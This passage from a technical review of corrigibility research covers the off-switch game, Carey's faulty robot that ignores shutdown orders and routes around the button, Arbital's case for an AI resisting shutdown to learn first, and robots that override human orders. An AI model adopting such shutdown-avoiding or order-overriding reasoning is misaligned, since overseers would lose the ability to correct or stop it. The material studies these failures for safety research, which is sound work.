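The robot that omits harm is indifferent between acting and asking only if it assumes the person never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is at stake. The robot that considers only the values 1 and 2 expects 1.5 from acting and 1.5 × (1 − e) from asking, so it prefers to act without asking if there is any chance of a mistake. The robot that also considers −5 expects 1.35 − 1.85e from asking, and it prefers to ask as long as the person is wrong less than about 27 per cent of the time.

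Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general rule for noisy humans. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and its slope, π′, measures how strongly that decision depends on what the action is worth. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The robot defers when its uncertainty and the human's judgement together outweigh that loss.

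They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has good reason not to defer, because it knows what it should do and the toddler does not. It would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. But a robot whose list omits the true reward reasons the same way about an adult. It is sure of its task and the adult's objection fits nothing on its list, so it dismisses the objection as the car would dismiss the toddler's.

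Neth adds that the robot may misunderstand the answer. In the more optimistic hotel example, suppose that Rob is equally likely to mishear Alice's yes as no and her no as yes. A short calculation shows that asking stops being worthwhile once that probability passes about 1.2 per cent. Neth also objects that some agents do not value information. The argument for asking assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it, and real systems can at best approximate exact Bayesian updating because it is so demanding. These objections apply even when the reward set is complete.

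### An ignored shutdown order

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the human's decision has to accept it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, instead studied robots that hear an order and then decide whether to follow it. He also dropped the assumption that the robot's reward function is correct except for the unknown parameter.

The hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action, and the robot assumes that the human is almost always right. The robot has this reward function in 90 per cent of games. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer's sign error changes the robot's reward for the risky action to 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

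A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. The human's advice can't change this, since it could only tell the robot which of two good outcomes to expect. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of games, and each of these games loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No human strategy can make up for this, because the average is about −1.05 even if the remaining games go as well as possible.

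Carey then added a shutdown option, worth 0, that becomes available once the robot has started on the risky path. When the human orders the faulty robot to shut down, it carries on because both values it considers possible are greater than 0.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of continuing | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

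Although the robot's list of parameters is complete, containing both 0 and 1, its list of rewards is incomplete because no value of θ makes the risky path worth −50. This is the off-switch game with beliefs of 2 and 54, where deferring gains nothing. A shutdown order would be a mistake under either of the robot's two rewards, so it does not change the robot's mind.

A small allowance for error would have changed the result. Suppose the faulty robot had given a probability of 0.01 to continuing being worth −50, split the rest equally between 2 and 54, and expected a mistaken shutdown order once in 200 games. Before the order, it would have valued continuing at about 27. After the order, the probability of −50 would have risen to about 0.67 and the value of continuing would have fallen to about −24, so the robot would have shut down.

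Carey's own remedy is to hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, so that shutdown does not depend on the robot's beliefs. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the robot ignores the recommendation. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The remedy works only while the robot cannot avoid the situation in which the button works. When Carey gave the robot a route around it, the faulty robot took that route, and the average turned negative again. He tried two repairs:

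- **A large reward for shutting down.** Working robots then shut down too, so the human gains nothing.
- **The same reward for shutting down as for carrying on.** The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs it a little, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as a chance to reuse the button's parts.

Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for the occasions when everything else has gone wrong. This is his answer to the objection that a sign error is an ordinary bug and that any method fails if somebody programs it wrongly. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and a more general one by Milli and colleagues (2017), assume a robot whose probabilities are right given the evidence. If the robot's reward function is wrong, its probabilities do not move towards the truth. Carey would rather depend on one small, verified piece of code than on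 a whole prior. Without such code, he argues, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe, which would be computationally intractable.

The calculation with a probability of 0.01 shows that a tiny allowance for a mistake is enough, provided the designers know which mistake to allow for. Carey says trivial changes to his example would show the same failure with an erroneous prior, and that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems.

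### More than one decision

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and it assumes that the human judges actions well and that the robot loses no reward by asking. Changing any of these conditions weakens the robot's deference, even when its list of possible rewards is complete.

Suppose the robot will make a hundred decisions, and can propose action a, worth −1 each time, or action b, worth 1 each time. It proposes a, and the human switches it off. The robot now knows that a is bad, but b might be good, and it has 99 decisions left to find out. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore try to stay on, do nothing for a turn and then propose b.

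Adding a third answer, "wait", would solve this problem. A person who might want something else from the robot can tell it to wait, so an order to switch off means that the robot has nothing useful to offer. The robot infers this by elimination, as the kitchen robots did when the cook did nothing, and the inference again depends on the list. If every reward on the list makes b worthwhile, the robot will treat the order to switch off as a mistake.

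People are also more likely to make mistakes in a longer game, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. A robot that accounts for this has more reason to discount their objections. Its designers could have it propose one small step at a time, but few people want an assistant that asks permission before it picks up each mug. If interrupting people has a downside, the best robot asks only when the expected benefit is larger, and sometimes acts without checking. That seems reasonable if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things it considers 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time.

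A richer set of answers, shorter proposals and a sensible threshold for asking at least partly remedy these difficulties. None of these remedies helps a robot that assigns zero probability to the person's real reward. In this sense, the range of rewards the prior covers matters more than the other assumptions.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human can see whether the action is good. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a generalisation by Garber and colleagues (2025) in which each side may have information that the other lacks. In this version, an agent that shares the human's goals can still resist shutdown because of something only it knows.

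### Learning first and deferring never

A robot that expects to learn more later has another option besides acting now and letting the human decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the difficulty with three candidate utilities. (A utility here plays the same part as a reward.)

The AI gives a probability of one third to each of U1, U2 and U3. It believes that the humans know which one is right, and that they would pursue it fairly well if left alone. It starts to pursue U1 and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. From this it infers that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at one half each. It could now choose one of the two, pursue a compromise or let the humans take over. It prefers shutdown to the compromise if

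½·U2(c) + ½·U3(c) < ½·U2(v2) + ½·U3(v3),

where c is the result of the best compromise, v2 is what the humans would bring about if U2 were right, and v3 is what they would bring about if U3 were right.

Suppose, for example, that the AI could score 10 on either U2 or U3 by pursuing that one alone, and that a compromise scores 5 on each. The humans are less capable than the AI, but they know which utility is right, so they score 7 on it. Shutdown is then worth 7 and the compromise 5, so the AI lets the programmers press the button. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game.

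Arbital then adds a policy in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers all the evidence it can about which utility is right, and pursues that one itself. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, this policy is worth 9, compared with 7 for shutdown. An AI that expects to learn the right utility therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed out that a robot with other sources of the same information might prefer to disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

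The true utility, V, may not be any of the three, in which case the AI moves towards the wrong target. Suppose that under V the humans' own efforts would be worth 100 and anything the AI might do for U2 or U3 would be worth 0. Neither number enters the AI's calculation, because the AI gives V a probability of zero. Arbital calls the result of updating on all the available evidence T, and argues that an AI which can predict that it will end up with T will behave from the start as if T were its fixed goal. When the evidence consists of human behaviour, the statistical results suggest that T would be the utility on the list whose predictions come closest to what people do.

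If V is on the list and the evidence can identify it, the AI may still refuse to shut down, but it then pursues what people really want.

Arbital argues that an AI loses its reason to defer if it believes that no observation can separate U2 from U3, a belief one might give it to keep it from learning too much. The AI defers because it expects humans to act differently, and appropriately, depending on which utility is right, and in that case it can learn from watching them. If humans would act the same way in either case, and what they did was good enough under both utilities, the AI could probably find something even better under both. And if nothing about human behaviour depends on which utility is right, the AI can average the utilities and treat the result as a fixed goal.

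### How much the example assumes

Scott Alexander published a short exchange about this problem between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI that thinks humans want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then fills the universe with red paperclips, whatever they do to stop it.

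Russell replies that the AI can become certain of something so bad only if its designers gave it a very strange prior, with zero probability on every utility except the ones about office supplies. He thinks the AI should start from a weak prior that covers many possibilities and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously. He also applies the off-switch argument to Arbital's extra policy. If the AI is not sure that people would want it to stay on and keep watching, for example because it is blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask them. If staying on is certain to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem.

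Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises the average of the remaining utilities. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone knows how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI would not let them edit the rule. Alexander declines to take a side. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody could correct.

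Russell is right about this example, since it depends entirely on leaving V out. But small published reward sets also leave out nearly everything, and a designer can make the same kind of omission without a prior as odd as the one about paperclips. The more important question is whether a prior broad enough to avoid the problem is feasible.

He also argues that a near miss would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true utility but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, people would get at least 99.9 per cent of what an AI with the true utility would have given them, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. This follows if "0.1 per cent different" describes the outcome. The statistical theorem, however, guarantees only that a hypothesis will be close in how well it predicts behaviour, and the example of the person with 99 days of boring work shows that a hypothesis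 can predict behaviour well but lead to a very different outcome. Even if a utility agrees with the true one in most situations, an agent that searches hard for the highest score may find it in one of the few where they disagree.

Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited data and computation. The AI has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable account of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. An AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could imitate people, including their mistakes. To do better than people, it would also need a model of which actions are mistakes, which accurate prediction alone does not provide.

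Suppose one person prefers tea and always takes the drink they prefer, while another prefers coffee and always takes the drink they like less. Both drink tea every time, so observing their choices cannot change the odds between them, and an AI that has both on its list will keep whatever odds its designers gave it at the start. This is another case in which Berk's subset has two members, and the evidence cannot identify the true reward even though it is on the list.

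Russell's reply assumes a prior that includes V and a learning process that leads to it. If Christiano is right, most of the difficulty lies in meeting these assumptions, so granting them comes close to assuming that the problem is already solved. Christiano allows that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Toy kitchens are an even narrower domain than driving.

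Some researchers have looked for forms of deference that do not depend on the reward set. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of utilities that is enough to make the agent corrigible in a version of the off-switch game with private information. It defines a yes-or-no test of whether the off switch works. The agent passes if waiting and then receiving an order to switch off would lead to a state in which it is off. The agent does not need to be unsure what people want to accept the order. Its designers still have to specify correctly which states count as "off", but that list is much shorter than a list of everything a person might value.

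## Simulations that remove the true reward from the agent's set

Researchers can simulate a robot whose model leaves out part of what the simulated person cares about, and measure how much worse the robot's help becomes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) does this with a robot that can refuse orders.

### Orders the robot can refuse

In each round, the person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The reward is again a weighted sum of features. The person knows the weights, θ, but sometimes orders a suboptimal action. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. No round affects the next, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

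Obedience here means the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot earns, on average, by acting on its own estimate:

autonomy advantage = E[ R(action taken) − R(action ordered) ].

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can only do better by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has an accurate prior and human model and acts on the mean of its beliefs about θ, it never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns θ, it obeys less, and eventually it follows only the best orders.

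The robot can't follow an order unless some θ in its reward set makes the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, with feature values [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. The actions are worth −(θ1 + θ2), 0 and θ1 + θ2, so the third is best when the sum of the weights is positive and the first is best when it is negative. The middle action can at most tie with the others, when the sum is zero, so even repeated orders to take it give the robot no reason to prefer it.

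Suppose the robot can turn the heating down, leave it alone or turn it up. Somebody who is comfortable wants it left alone. The robot's reward set is infinite, since each weight can be any number, but it describes only people who want more heat, want less or don't care. A third feature, equal to 1 when the heating stays as it is and 0 otherwise, would let the robot represent the comfortable person.

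### Missing and extra features

The simulations used ten actions and ten features. Milli and colleagues drew the person's weights and each action's features from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They set the person's rationality parameter to 2. Their formula divides an action's value by this number instead of multiplying by it, so it corresponds to β = 0.5 in the noisily rational model given earlier. The robot had no prior and used the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable.

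The researchers then gave the robot from 1 to 20 features, while the person still cared about the original ten. Milli and colleagues plotted the results at the start, after 10 steps and after 100. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct ten. Its advantage stayed positive and would still converge to the maximum, because the robot can learn that the extra weights are zero.

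Both effects on obedience come from how well the robot can explain an order. A robot that lacks a feature treats orders based on that feature as mistakes and overrides them, as the coffee robot did with light drinks. A robot with extra features has more ways to explain an odd order.

The harm depends on how many features the robot is missing. Because the simulated features are independent, a robot that lacks some of them still learns the right relative weights for the rest, so its long-run performance can be calculated from the simulation's design. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and the person's own orders are worth about 3.3.

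| How many of the ten features the robot has | Long-run reward per round | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 | About 0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| All 10, with or without extras | 4.7 | 1.4 |

So a robot can be missing nearly half of the features the person cares about and still do better in the long run than one that obeys. This is partly because the simulated person gives fairly poor orders. If the person always gave the best order, obedience would earn the full 4.7, and a robot missing any feature would do harm by acting independently.

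The robot is much less sensitive to a wrong assumption about how much noise there is in the person's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that, for the maximum-likelihood robot, this mistake scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the action it considers best does not change. They show that this result does not hold for the robot that acts on the mean of its beliefs.

### Small sets and incomplete sets

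Removing features makes the reward set both smaller and incomplete, so this experiment can't separate the effects of size and incompleteness. The convergence proof helps separate them because it applies to a set of any size that includes the true θ. A robot choosing between just two candidates would reach the maximum advantage, as long as one of them was the true θ.

The size of the list does matter when the true θ is missing from it. Suppose the designers fill the robot's list with random weight vectors of the same magnitude as the person's. In the simulated world, acting on a wrong θ earns more than obeying if the cosine between it and the true θ is above about 0.7. With ten features, roughly one random candidate in 120 is that close. A list of ten wrong candidates therefore contains a good enough one about 8 per cent of the time, while a list of a thousand almost always does. Adding the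 true θ to the list of ten would let the robot earn the maximum.

In this setting, a small list of rewards does little harm in the long run if it includes the true reward, and a large list can partly make up for leaving it out. The large list helps only if rewards vary smoothly, so that nearby weights lead to similarly good actions. It would not help in the heating example, where no choice of weights comes close to describing the comfortable person.

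A short, complete list can still cause trouble early on, as it did for the person who wanted the wide shape in the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Milli and colleagues show more generally that a robot that relies on a prior may refuse a first order even when some θ in its set makes that order best. The maximum-likelihood robot follows every such order if the designers cap its weights at a large enough size. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to the first order.

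### Ten orders as a test

The robot can use this property to check for missing features. For the first ten rounds, it obeys every order. It also treats each order as if it were the first, estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its features are adequate, it should agree with the order nearly every time. If the agreement rate is noticeably below 100 per cent, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and obeys every later order. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate.

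In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were. Unlike the kitchen robots that moved from one listed recipe to another, it can conclude that no reward in its set explains the person's behavior, and it then has something safe to do.

The test is better at finding large gaps than small ones. A robot with a single feature can only favour the action with the most or the least of that feature, so eight of the ten actions are never best, and ten orders will almost certainly reveal the problem. With nine features, each of the ten actions is best under some choice of weights, so the robot agrees with every order and passes, although it lacks a feature the person cares about. In this simulation the error is mostly harmless, since nine features are enough for a large advantage. It would matter more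 if the tenth feature were rarely relevant but very important, such as whether a child is standing in the way.

Carey, whose faulty robot ignored a shutdown order, objects that the test also relies on the robot perceiving the person's actions correctly. In his example, the person repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the robot models the two as a single action, which it always carries out in the worse way. During the trial period, the robot sees the person choose this one action every time, so it predicts the choice perfectly and passes the test. It then takes the worse action forever, so if the better action was shutting down, it has learned to ignore the off switch.

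His example involves a faulty model of the world, so it is not strictly a case of a missing reward. But it shows that the test measures whether the robot's rewards can explain the orders as the robot perceives them.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can also leave things out of a reward they write themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

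A designer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target across a grid of dirt and grass. She wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. She does not think about lava, which is absent from the training map but present in the maps the robot will face later.

The method assumes that Alice is likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, on the training map. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w a candidate for the weights she really has. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals along the robot's path when it pursues w̃ on the training map. Then

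P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, β is how good a designer Alice is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. If Alice secretly liked grass, a different written reward would have suited her better, so the probability of such a w falls.

The training map contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore multiplies zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w). Its probabilities stay the same as in the prior, so the robot infers nothing from Alice's failure to mention lava.

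This uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it can take four steps through one lava cell or six steps around it, each step is worth −1, and the extra weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. On average the lava adds nothing, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the short route, for −4 instead of −6. In the off-switch game, an equally uncertain robot would have asked the human first, but this one cannot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible weights and choose the path that does best in the worst case.

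| Sampled rewards | Worst case through the lava | Worst case around it | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 | −14 | −6 | Around |
| Lava is worth 0 or 10 | −4 | −6 | Through |
| The robot reads lava as dirt | −4 | −6 | Through |

The robot is cautious only in the first row. In the second, no reward in the sample makes lava harmful. In the third, the robot would avoid lava if it could recognise it, but its features have the same values for lava as for dirt, so every possible w gives the two the same reward.

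Worst-case planning needs a reference point for rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. In preliminary tests, the best reference was the average features of the training map. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything new, including things Alice would have loved, such as an enormous pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the real solution to be for the robot to ask the designer more questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions over several environments with planning that either assumes the worst case or subtracts a penalty for high variance.

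### When the features can tell lava from dirt

The experiments measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps had 5 per cent lava. The comparison robot took the written reward literally.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the second, two sensors agreed on the training map, but on the test map one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for those lava cells, while the cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors agreed on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method reliably avoided both problems in these simple settings. They acknowledge that an indicator for a terrain nobody planned for is unrealistic.

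Two harder conditions therefore replaced the terrain indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she had 1,000 examples from these three kinds of terrain, the only ones she knew about. In one condition, she fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers. The results were close to those with indicators, and the robot avoided lava even though it had no feature for lava. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the reward to the labels. All the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

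Alice forgot lava in both conditions, so her omission can't explain the difference between them. The 50 raw numbers differ for lava, so some of the possible weights penalise it, which gives the robot a reason for caution. The classifier replaces those numbers with labels for the terrain Alice remembered, which removes much of the information that made lava recognisable.

Features can distinguish every kind of terrain and still be unable to express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of encoding terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. In their maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is red plus green, so under any weighted sum the target's reward equals the rewards for lava and grass added together. No weights can reward the target and penalise both lava and grass, so Alice's true reward is not in the robot's set.

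*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the set of rewards sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than a single written reward. The designers still have to decide how much correlation to expect.

### Simulations from 2026

Recent simulations mostly vary what the person shows the robot and keep the true reward in the robot's set of possible rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. The reward has four features: the distances to a laptop, to a person and to the table top, and how upright the cup is. The demonstrator gives ten demonstrations that ignore one or two of these features. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the ones it is unsure about and requests up to five more demonstrations.

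When one feature was neglected, this method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. It also helped when two were neglected, though how much depended on the pair. But the robot had all four features from the start, and Merker and colleagues state that they assume a suitable set of candidates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which examines what a robot should ask once it has found a neglected feature, makes the same assumption.

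Merker and colleagues also doubled the number of features by adding an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Their method considers every combination of features the demonstrator might have neglected, so eight features give 256 combinations instead of 16. The language model GPT-5.2 first removed the features it classed as irrelevant, and the robot still matched or beat the random alternatives. This fits the 2017 finding that extra features do little harm. Removing features is riskier, because the filter may drop one the person cares about, which is the case Milli and colleagues studied. The simulation could not test this risk for the four added objects, because its simulated people never cared about them.

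The flexibility of the reward model also affects how precisely a robot can learn. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated robot learned preferences by asking questions. Choosing the questions well reduced the number it needed to reach a 10 per cent error rate from 958 to 413. Identifying the reward with high precision still required a sufficiently expressive reward model, because better questions don't add rewards to the set the robot is searching.

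*On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated players of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, then tested it on players who made kinds of mistakes absent from its training. The assistant had no fixed list of mistakes to choose from, and it helped more than an earlier method did. However, the test did not introduce new goals for the players.

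### What simulated people cannot show

In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the simulated person chooses orders by the same formula that the robot uses to interpret them. The robot's model is wrong only in missing part of the reward, and that part is a random number unrelated to anything the robot can measure. The smooth decline from ten features to one depends on this. The things a real person values are often connected, so another feature may stand in for a missing one until the connection breaks, as it did for the two sensors on the lava map.

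The researchers also have to invent the missing value. They can delete a feature or hide some lava because they know about it, so a simulation tests only gaps that somebody has thought of. The simulated person's behaviour also doesn't change when the robot refuses an order. A real person might repeat the order, exaggerate, take over or give up, and each response would give the robot different evidence. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a 2026 study with real users, participants complained that one assistant often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting with wrong guesses about their goal.

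Merker and colleagues' simulated demonstrator always attends to whatever feature the robot asks about, so to compare the simulation with people, they recruited 12 participants to teach a real robot arm. They told the participants all four objectives in advance and reminded them before each round. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed the participants what it had learned so far. Extra teaching therefore helped only when the robot named a feature, even though the participants knew the objectives and the robot could represent all of them.

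## Robot experiments in which people care about something the robot cannot represent

The robot arm that Merker and colleagues tested with 12 people had a feature for each of the four objectives its teachers had in mind. In an earlier line of experiments, the arm had no feature for something the person cared about. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe an arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because they want it to keep its distance. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it has one for distance to the table, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. The robot therefore learns that the person wants the cup closer to the table, and carries it lower for the rest of the task.

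### How the robot misreads a push

The paper works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the robot looks for the path with the lowest total. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push would bend its whole planned path. The usual learning rule then changes the feature weights, θ, in proportion to the change in features:

θ_new = θ_old − α · (Φ_bent − Φ_planned).

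Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose height above the table is the only feature, the push lowers its total by 1, and α is 0.5. The weight on height then rises by 0.5. Pushing sideways as well, however hard, would not change this increase, because no feature measures sideways movement.

The remedy uses the effort behind the push. Somebody who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u. If people are noisily rational and dislike effort, then among all the pushes that produce this change,

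P(u) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp( −βλ · (|u|² − |u*|²) ),

approximately, where k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push and λ is the cost of effort. The reward weights drop out, because every push in the comparison leads to the same features. Designers normally fix the rationality parameter β in advance. Here the robot chooses the β that makes the observed push most probable. The logarithm of the expression is (k/2) · ln β − βλ · (|u|² − |u*|²), and its slope is zero at

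β̂ = k / ( 2λ · (|u|² − |u*|²) ).

Consider an example with two directions, sideways and down, and λ = 1. A person who wants the arm to keep away pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down, so |u|² is 10. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so |u*|² is 1 and β̂ is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. A person who wants the cup lower might push 1 down and 0.2 sideways, which gives a β̂ of 2/(2 × 0.04) = 25.

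The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that one of its features explains the push, and shrinks the learning step accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old − α · w · (Φ_bent − Φ_planned), with w = Γ1 / (Γ1 + Γ0).

Γ1 is the probability, given β̂, that a known feature explains the push, multiplied by the likelihood of the change in features if it does. Γ0 is the same product for a push that no known feature explains, in which case the robot treats the change in features as random scatter around its plan. Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent chance that a known feature explains the sideways push, and the change in features is equally likely either way. Then w is 0.1, and the weight on height rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5. The robot follows the usual rule when w is 1 and learns nothing when w is 0.

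### The same check for demonstrations

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot keeps a probability b for every pair of a reward and a rationality level, and updates it after each demonstrated path x:

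P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · θ·Φ(x)) / Σx′ exp(−β · θ·Φ(x′)),

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b_old(θ, β).

In the experiments, the sum ran over 1,500 sampled paths, and the robot considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. All the weight vectors had length 1. Without that restriction, doubling θ and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, so β would mean nothing by itself.

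Suppose there are only four paths and two listed rewards. If the person wants the cup near the table, the penalty is 0 for a low path, 1 for a direct one, 2 for a wide one around the laptop and 3 for a detour around the person. If the person wants the cup away from the laptop, the penalties are 2, 1, 0 and 2, in the same order. One robot fixes β at 2. Another gives equal probability to β = 2 (fairly rational) and β = 0.1 (almost random). Both start with even odds on the two rewards.

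| | After a low path | After a detour around the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with β fixed at 2 | 98% sure of "near the table" | 88% sure of "away from the laptop" |
| Robot that estimates β | 82% sure of "near the table" | 53% sure of "away from the laptop" |
| Its probability that β is 2 | 63% | 4% |

The detour fits neither reward well, but the first robot has to choose between them and becomes fairly sure of the one that fits slightly better. The second robot concludes that the person looks almost random under both rewards, and it hardly changes its mind about what they want. The drawback of this caution is that after the low path, the second robot is right but less certain than the first.

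### Tests on recorded data

Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations by asking 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers told people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it gave all the rewards almost equal probability and concentrated its probability for β on the lowest values.

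Another 12 people each pushed the moving arm once, to change its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn from these pushes. Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had represented different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for most unexplained pushes. Unexplained pushes still noticeably changed the features the robot did represent, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a good deal that people did not intend to teach it.

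The researchers also used these recordings for calibration. For each feature, they fitted one distribution of β̂ to explained pushes and another to unexplained ones, and the robot used these distributions in the next experiment. They warn that without such calibration, the settings can profoundly affect how well the method works. A designer therefore needs examples of people correcting something the robot cannot represent, and so has to know about at least some missing features before people start using the robot.

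### The in-person study

In the live experiment, 12 people (six women and six men, ten of them with a technical background) corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. Each person tried the usual rule and the cautious one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature it needed in only one task of each pair. In the other, the researchers told participants to correct any unwanted side effects as well.

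Bobu and colleagues used two objective measures. The first was regret, the gap between the feature totals of the ideal path and those of the robot's path. The second was the total distance the robot's weights moved while it learned, which is long if the robot keeps learning things it then has to unlearn.

| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the cautious rule (p = 0.001) |
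| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with the cautious rule (p = 0.0025) |

The participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The 2020 article reports the same results, so they come from a single study of 12 people.

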